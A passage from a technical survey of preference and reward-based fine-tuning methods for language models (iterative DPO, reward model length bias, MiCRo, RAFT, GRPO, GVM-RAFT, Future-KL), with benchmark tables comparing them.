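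Dong and colleagues replace the theory's enhancer by pairing the best response with the worst, reasoning that the two should be as different as possible. This gives DPO clean labels, but like best-of-8 in the 2023 experiments, it isn't exploration in the theorem's sense, because the reward model's ranking is most certain for that pair.

### Results

Three of the tests measure chat quality. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are the length-corrected win rates. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers on a scale of 1 to 10 in two-turn conversations. The Arena-Hard figures are win rates on 500 difficult prompts from real users. The other tests cover math (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and coding (HumanEval and MBPP).

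| Test | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 | 22.9 |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.17 | 8.46 | 8.16 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| GSM8K | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| MMLU | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| ARC | 61.4 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 59.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 43.9 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
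| MBPP | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 61.1 |

The TruthfulQA score of 60.4 may be a slip, because Dong and colleagues give 62.2 for the same model elsewhere, as does RLHFlow.

In mid-2024 these were excellent chat scores for an open model of this size. The model also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and Tulu-2-DPO-70B, an open model almost nine times as large, although GPT-4 Turbo was far ahead with 55.0 on AlpacaEval 2. The scores are now of historical interest. In RLHFlow's own table from later in 2024, Meta's next small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already scores 50.0 on MATH, a harder math test, compared with 31.3 for the RLHFlow model.

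Dong and colleagues present the gap between the DPO columns as the advantage of online training, but the two runs also used different data. The offline run made one pass over Nectar, a different public dataset, with other prompts, responses from other models and labels from a different source. The difference of 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 is too large to dismiss, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sampling the model's own responses from the effects of the new reward model and the prompts.

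The losses in coding are small. On HumanEval, the drop from SFT to iterative DPO is one problem out of 164, and in RLHFlow's later evaluation of the released models the score rose slightly, from 63.4 to 64.0. A second version of the recipe started from a better SFT model, and its HumanEval score rose from 66.5 to 68.3 over three rounds. The better start also raised the final MATH score from the first version's 31.3 to 44.4, but the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 30.9 to 31.3. These results fit Dong and colleagues' view that a model acquires its skills in pretraining and SFT, and that iterative DPO helps it use them.

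Much of the change from DPO was in presentation. When asked what gremolata is, the offline model replied with a paragraph, while the iterative model listed the ingredients and added instructions and proportions. Dong and colleagues found that the iterative model's responses generally had more detail, bullet points and bold text, and they attribute much of its higher win rate to this clearer structure. GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench may also have favored the iterative model, because GPT-4 had labeled many of the comparisons used to train the reward model.

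### Length, and how much depends on the reward model

Reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores, and a policy trained on those scores learns to write longer responses. To measure this bias in reward models, Dong and colleagues sampled responses to 2,000 prompts and computed the correlation between reward and length for each prompt. The correlation averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for the new reward model. They suggest that three of the added datasets helped, because their preferred responses are shorter on average than their rejected ones.

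Even a weak bias adds up over three rounds of choosing the extremes, so they also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,a)=\hat r(x,a)-\lambda|a|$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of characters in the response and λ = 0.001, so an extra 1,000 characters lower the score by one point, enough to shift an even comparison to 73–27. A third run used UltraRM-13B as the reward model, with no length penalty.

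| Reward used in the loop | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average length | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7 | 64.6 | 60.8 |
| The same, with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 62.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 | 78.9 | 63.7 | 60.8 |

The penalty made responses 42% shorter and brought both coding scores back to at least the SFT level. It also moved the scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, about 7 points in opposite directions. Only the AlpacaEval 2 score was corrected for length, so either score alone would be misleading about the penalty's effect.

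The run with UltraRM-13B scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than offline DPO, which scored 22.5. With this weaker reward model, three rounds of sampling from the current policy helped little on that test. Dong and colleagues point to the reward model's poor reasoning and give the example of heavily commented code, which it rates as helpful even though the comments don't help the user.

They also warn against reading too much into such scores. They could get 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but scores on academic benchmarks then dropped significantly, so they chose the model to present after people had looked at its responses to random prompts. That model's AlpacaEval 2 score also depended on the judge's settings, rising from 31.3 to 37.2 with a configuration that agrees better with people.

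### New responses, but no new human judgments

Dong and colleagues call their method online because the responses come from the current policy. But no person compares those responses during training; a learned model supplies pseudo-labels instead. Salesforce states in its model card for *Llama-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-R* that the model needed no additional labels from people or GPT-4. By Xiong and colleagues' definition, the method is therefore offline, like RAFT.

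The theorem about online learning assumes that new labels reflect the true reward. When one fixed reward model labels every round, the loop can at best approach the optimal policy for that reward model, including its mistakes. Suppose people like two responses equally, the SFT model gives them equal probability, and the reward model scores the longer one half a point higher. At η = 0.1, the optimal policy for that reward model gives the longer response 99.3% of the time. More rounds won't correct this, because the reward model repeats the error in each one. Human labels would reveal the error by splitting evenly between the two responses.

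Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they use a proxy. They expect it to work because they conjecture that a reward model usually generalizes better than a policy, so it can still rank new responses sensibly where the policy alone would go wrong. Consistent with this, multi-step RSO had already achieved most of the hybrid method's gain without new labels. Zhang was still teaching this view in lectures in July 2026, as "judgment is easier than generation", using the example that OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

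The main evidence in those lectures comes from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers mostly at Apple, with Zhang as the last author. A policy trained with DPO implies a reward, so it could in principle label its own responses. Lin and colleagues trained this implicit reward and an ordinary reward model on the same comparisons. The two were about equally accurate on held-out data from the same source, where the ordinary reward model was ahead in 52% of experiments, but it was ahead in over 90% on data from other sources. It also did better in a test on new responses from the RLHF Workflow policy itself.

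They then ran iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, with the RLHF Workflow prompts. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Judge in the loop | Start | After offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

This experiment is a cleaner test of iteration than the main one in *RLHF Workflow*, because the reward model was trained on the same UltraFeedback comparisons as the offline DPO policy. The 3.77-point gain therefore required more prompts but no additional preference labels, and nearly all of it came in the first round. The experiment made a single comparison on a small model and included no run with new human labels, so it supports using a separate reward model but doesn't show that one can replace human labelers.

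The slogan may not explain the result. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) accept that implicit rewards often generalize worse, but they reject the explanation that this is because the policy must also learn the harder task of generating responses. (Lin is the lead author of the 2024 study.) An implicit reward depends only on how much a response's probability changed relative to the reference model. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a trillion to three in a trillion and leaves the probabilities of wrong answers unchanged, the implicit reward ranks the correct answer first, but the policy will practically never generate it.

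Razin and colleagues proved this in general and tested it on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, even though the underlying policy couldn't produce any valid routes.

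They instead attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, whereas an implicit reward adds up the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the reward of one response may not raise the reward of a paraphrase. In their experiments, implicit rewards did worse than ordinary reward models on paraphrased and translated responses but about as well or better on new subjects such as math and code. Judging can be easier than generating, as the Hamiltonian example shows, but that isn't why DPO's implicit reward falls behind. The advice to use a separate reward model still holds for a training loop in which the policy's wording keeps changing.

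### One reward for everyone

A reward model could rank responses perfectly by average preference and still serve many users badly. Suppose half of users prefer a short answer to a long one 90% of the time, and the other half have the opposite preference. The pooled labels split evenly, so a Bradley-Terry model scores the two answers equally no matter how much data it is trained on, even though each user usually prefers one of them.

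Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, a paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP 2025 with Zhang among its authors, prove a general version of this. If the labels come from groups with different rewards, the error of any single Bradley-Terry model stays above a floor that rises as the groups disagree more. Their alternative has several reward functions, or heads, and a router that decides how much each one counts for a given prompt:

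$$P(a_1\succ a_2\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,a_1)-r_k(x,a_2)\big)$$

In the first stage, Shen and colleagues freeze an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model and train the heads and the router on top of it. The training needs only ordinary comparisons, with no record of who preferred what or why. An extra term in the loss keeps one head from dominating.

A mixture alone can't help in the example above, because the prompt doesn't show which kind of user is asking. The second stage gives the router some context, such as an instruction to be concise, along with about 50 labeled examples for each quality users might care about. For each example, it multiplies a head's weight by $e^{-L_k/\tau}$, where $L_k$ is that head's loss on the example and τ controls the size of the step, and rescales the weights to sum to one. With τ = 1, this update is Bayes' rule. If two heads start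 with equal weight, and one gave the user's actual choice a probability of 90% while the other gave it 30%, their weights become 75% and 25%. The second stage then trains the router to reproduce the new weights from the context.

Shen and colleagues tested how often MiCRo predicts the preferred response when the context states what the user wants. On HelpSteer2, which covers qualities such as correctness and verbosity, MiCRo was right 78.3% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a single reward. On RPR, where the criteria include humor and scientific rigor, the figures were 82.2% and 65.9%.

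The large gap on RPR partly reflects the training data. Shen and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all criteria agreed, so the single reward had to learn from contradictory labels. When they trained on about 700,000 comparisons from the RLHF Workflow project instead, the single reward reached 80.0% on RPR, and MiCRo reached 81.1%. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the contexts were explicit and partly artificial, whereas real users often leave their preferences unstated.

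## RAFT in training for mathematical reasoning, from 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. For math problems, DeepSeek replaced the learned reward model with a program that compares the final answer with the known one. In an example from Zhang's lectures, the prompt is to solve 2x + 5 = 17. A response that ends with x = 6 gets a reward of 1, and one that ends with x = 7 gets 0. For code, the program runs tests. Researchers call these rewards verifiable.

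This training for mathematical reasoning no longer uses human feedback. People wrote the problems and their answers, but nobody compares the model's responses, and no reward model is trained to predict human preferences. Zhang taught RLHF and this kind of training in separate lectures at a summer school in Orléans in July 2026. Both still use the KL-penalised objective.

Zhang listed the main risk with human feedback as a misspecified reward model and reward hacking, and the main risk with verifiable rewards as a check that is incomplete because it covers the outcome but none of the steps. Under such a check, a response that reaches x = 6 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

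DeepSeek still used preferences to train R1. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards alone. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised examples, a stage of rejection sampling and fine-tuning much like a round of RAFT, and a final stage that combined rule-based rewards with preference rewards. According to Zhang, these later stages mainly improved general quality. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, R1-Zero scored 77.9% and R1 scored 79.8%.

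### GRPO and RAFT on the same eight responses

DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which removes PPO's critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO applies each response's advantage to all of its tokens, with PPO's clipping, which makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Correct responses get a larger advantage when they are rarer, so a single correct response out of 8 would get 2.65. If all 8 are wrong or all 8 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns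 nothing from the prompt.

When 2 of 8 sampled responses are correct, RAFT fine-tunes on those 2 and ignores the other 6. It keeps every correct response because many can now tie for the highest reward. It learns nothing from a prompt with no correct response. But when all 8 are correct, RAFT trains on all of them, which makes the policy more likely to repeat them.

### The 2025 comparison

After DeepSeek-R1, many open projects adopted GRPO without testing it against simpler methods. Xiong, Yao and colleagues, including Zhang, made that comparison in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025). The team was again from Salesforce AI Research and UIUC.

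Zhang and his colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, on Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 math problems with known answers. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts, with four responses per prompt for RAFT and GRPO. Because the policy changes while it trains on a batch, later updates use responses from a slightly outdated policy. An improved version, RAFT++, corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio as PPO does.

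The scores below are average accuracy on three math benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench), with 16 sampled responses per problem.

| Method | Qwen, 7B | LLaMA, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

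Plain RAFT came close to PPO but stayed 4.0 and 2.5 points behind GRPO. RAFT++, which adds probability ratios and clipping from PPO, cut those gaps to 0.2 and 0.8 points. Both techniques were necessary to nearly match GRPO, because RAFT with the ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

To find out where GRPO's advantage comes from, Xiong and colleagues started with Reinforce, the basic method that multiplies each response's update by its reward, here +1 for correct and −1 for wrong. They then added parts of GRPO one at a time, using the LLaMA model. Dropping the prompts whose responses were all wrong gave the largest gain. Dropping only the prompts whose responses were all correct helped little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They concluded that GRPO beats Reinforce mainly because it discards prompts with no correct response. On such a prompt, Reinforce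 lowers the probability of all four responses without a correct one to learn from. The model may still be able to solve these problems, since a model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail four times in a row 41% of the time.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives an all-wrong prompt zero weight, so that variant should have gained about as much as filtering did. But it didn't improve the reward, and it moved further from the initial policy. The experiment shows that all-wrong prompts hurt plain Reinforce, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of GRPO's parts.

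Reinforce-Rej, a method based on this finding, drops every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong and runs plain Reinforce on the rest. It scored about as well as GRPO and stayed closer to the initial policy at the same reward.

### What the wrong answers contribute

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 iterations and ended up behind. Xiong and colleagues traced the slowdown to low entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and a policy with low entropy keeps writing the same solution, so it rarely discovers a better one.

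Training on a correct response takes probability away from all other responses, including correct solutions that the policy did not sample. Best-of-K selection caused the same narrowing in the original RAFT, and checking the final answer doesn't remove it. Penalising a wrong response instead frees probability for the alternatives.

When the researchers raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster, entropy fell less and RAFT++ performed better in the later stages of training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides a more direct test. Of the variants compared, training only on tokens with non-negative advantages caused the most severe collapse in entropy, while training only on tokens with non-positive advantages kept entropy high.

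A response with nine sound steps and an error in the tenth gets the same −1 reward as nonsense. Xiong and colleagues suggest that such coarse feedback limits what a model can learn from wrong answers, and they recommend selecting negative examples more carefully instead of using all of them.

A response can also reach the correct answer through poor reasoning. The filter in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) judges the reasoning steps as well as the answer, and prefers correct responses whose steps are good. RAFT++ with this filter did better than ordinary RAFT++ with either four or eight responses per prompt. The quality of the reasoning therefore matters even among correct responses, which confirms the risk described in Zhang's lectures.

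### GVM-RAFT: more samples for harder prompts

RAFT samples the same number of responses to every prompt. With 8 samples, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields about 7 correct responses, most of them redundant, while one that it solves 5% of the time usually yields none. The training data therefore over-represent problems the model can already solve. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), with Zhang as last author, derived a better way to divide the samples among prompts in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*.

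They treat the reasoning as a hidden variable between the problem and its answer. The ideal update would average over all the reasoning that leads to the correct answer, weighted by how likely the model is to produce it. RAFT estimates that average from the correct responses it happens to sample, and the estimate is noisy when there are few of them. For prompt $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of responses that are correct, $n_i$ the number of samples, and $G_i$ the typical size of the gradient from a correct response, meaning how strongly it would change the model. The variance of the whole update is at most

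$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i\,n_i}$$

With a fixed total $N=\sum_i n_i$, the bound is smallest when $n_i\propto G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$, because moving a sample from one prompt to another then no longer lowers it. For example, if two prompts have equal gradients and success rates of 64% and 4%, the harder one gets four times as many samples. With 100 samples, splitting them 20 to 80 instead of 50 to 50 lowers the bound by about 26%.

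Taken literally, the rule would spend most of the budget on problems that the model can't solve at all, or whose listed answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore give less weight to prompts with very low success rates, and the final rule is

$$n_i\;\propto\;\frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i+\alpha/p_i^{\,\beta-1}}}$$

where α > 0 and β ≥ 2 set how sharply the allocation falls to zero as $p_i$ does. (Another way to get correct responses to hard problems is to put the answer in the prompt, as an earlier method called STaR does. In their preliminary experiments, models given the answer often wrote wrong reasoning and then stated the right result.)

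In practice, GVM-RAFT++ first samples some trial responses to each prompt to estimate $p_i$ and $G_i$, and it repeats this every 10 updates. The scores are averages over five math benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ | 36.42 | 49.06 |
| GVM-RAFT++ | 39.64 | 49.13 |
| GRPO | 38.11 | 49.07 |
| GRPO with the same allocation | 40.42 | 49.86 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 3.2 points with RAFT++ and 2.3 with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model gained practically nothing with RAFT++ and 0.8 points with GRPO. In the RAFT++ comparison, the GVM run also had a higher upper clipping limit, so the GRPO results are clearer evidence of the allocation rule's effect.

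On the smaller model, GVM-RAFT++ with 8 trial responses per prompt learned about twice as fast as RAFT++, measured in update steps, and with 32 it learned about four times as fast. The saving in computing time is smaller, because the step count leaves out generating the trial responses and computing their gradients, and there were as many trial responses per prompt as training responses on average. More trial responses do help to find hard but solvable problems. A problem with a 5% success rate gets no correct responses in 66% of 8-response trials but in only 19% of 32-response trials.

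### Future-KL: charging a token for the drift that follows

In GRPO, the KL penalty on a token usually reflects only that token's own departure from the reference model. But the token also changes the context for everything after it. A response that opens with an unusual method may continue in unusual ways, and the usual penalty on the opening tokens doesn't account for those later departures.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive the correction from the gradient of the penalised objective. Zhang is again the last author. For token $t$ of response $i$, which has $T_i$ tokens, the new advantage is

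$$\hat A_{i,t}=\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}}-\eta\sum_{j=t}^{T_i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,j}\mid x,a_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{i,j}\mid x,a_{i,<j})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $a_{i,<j}$ stands for the tokens before position $j$. If three tokens have log-ratios of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the first pays for all three (0.8η), the second for two (0.7η) and the third for itself (0.2η). The calculation needs no critic and no extra pass through the model.

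The penalty has to be applied after GRPO's normalization. For right-or-wrong rewards, Yao and colleagues show that GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ rather than the success rate $p$. The slope of that function is 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.01$. If the penalty is part of the reward, the normalization rescales it too, so its strength varies from prompt to prompt. In a group of eight wrong answers, tiny differences in the penalty would become full-sized advantages. Training collapsed in all three models they tried when the penalty was inside the reward.

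They trained Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 math problems and measured pass@16, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. These are the means over their six benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, ordinary penalty | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| GRPO, future-KL penalty | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

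At 30 billion parameters, the future-KL version scored highest on all six benchmarks and had higher entropy and less drift than the version with the ordinary penalty. At 4 billion, the ordinary penalty did better on average and led by 8.7 points on the 2025 AIME. The large gain at 30 billion is partly due to weak baselines. With the ordinary penalty, the 30-billion model scored 22.0 on the 2025 AIME, while the 4-billion model scored 50.9. A larger model from the same family shouldn't do so much worse, which suggests that the settings for that run were poor.

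### Where RAFT does worse

Other groups have found larger gaps between RAFT and GRPO than Xiong and colleagues did. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school math problems, with 8 responses per prompt. They also ran a version of GRPO that sets negative advantages to zero, which isolates the effect of the wrong answers. The scores are averages over five English math benchmarks:

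| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |

RAFT trailed by little more than a point on the two larger models. The smallest model collapsed into very short responses within 20 steps and finished far below its untrained score of 19.8. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential. Their reward may have contributed to the collapse, because it gave 0.1 points for correct formatting. When every response to a prompt was wrong, RAFT and the positive-only GRPO could reinforce a well-formatted wrong answer, whereas Xiong and colleagues' version of RAFT would have dropped the prompt.

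They also found that GRPO did as well or better without clipping. This doesn't contradict the RAFT++ result, since they removed the probability ratios along with the clipping, while RAFT++ performed worse without clipping because it still used the ratios.

RAFT fell further behind when the task was judging code. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to pick the one correct program out of two to five candidates. RAFT trailed GRPO by about 12.6 points at each model size (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), and the smallest RAFT model barely beat random guessing (32.3% against 32.1%). Here the larger models trained unstably, with rewards that levelled off or fell, so RAFT's trouble isn't confined to very small models. At 14 billion parameters, however, a RAFT training step cost about $13, compared with $37 for GRPO, and RAFT was only 1.6 points behind on the hardest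 comparisons.

Both of these studies used versions of plain RAFT, which also trailed GRPO in the 2025 comparison. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) tested RAFT++ on models that operate websites, and RAFT++ trailed GRPO there too. In one model, entropy dropped from 0.057 to 0.010 under RAFT++ but settled near 0.025 under GRPO. That matches the 2025 explanation, although *AsyncWebRL* includes no controlled experiment that isolates the cause.

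In the newest and most careful comparison, *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting puzzles with exact answers, using at most 100 prompts. The RAFT-style method sampled 192 responses per prompt only once, from the untrained model, and fine-tuned on the correct ones. Chaudhry tuned this method with 27 trial runs and did not tune GRPO. GRPO still scored 8.4 points higher on easy prompts and 9.2 points higher on mixed ones, where both methods had the same number of samples.

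Chaudhry then tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from its choice of prompts. The fine-tuning method was trained on only the 73 prompts that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, since such prompts give GRPO a signal. Its score did not improve, and GRPO led by 10.9 points on the same prompts. Three rounds of fresh sampling, which is closer to real RAFT, narrowed the gap by 3.2 points. The rest could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its 300 rounds of fresh samples, or other differences. Chaudhry notes that this doesn't contradict the near-tie of 2025, because RAFT++ sampled from the current policy at every iteration and drew on far more problems.

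Most of GRPO's improvement was on hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of them, the single-round fine-tuned models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. About a third of the prompts in the mixed set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses used for fine-tuning. GVM-RAFT was designed to reduce this imbalance, and Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of responses per prompt might narrow the gap between the two methods. Neither method taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98 of 100 test problems, and no trained model solved more.
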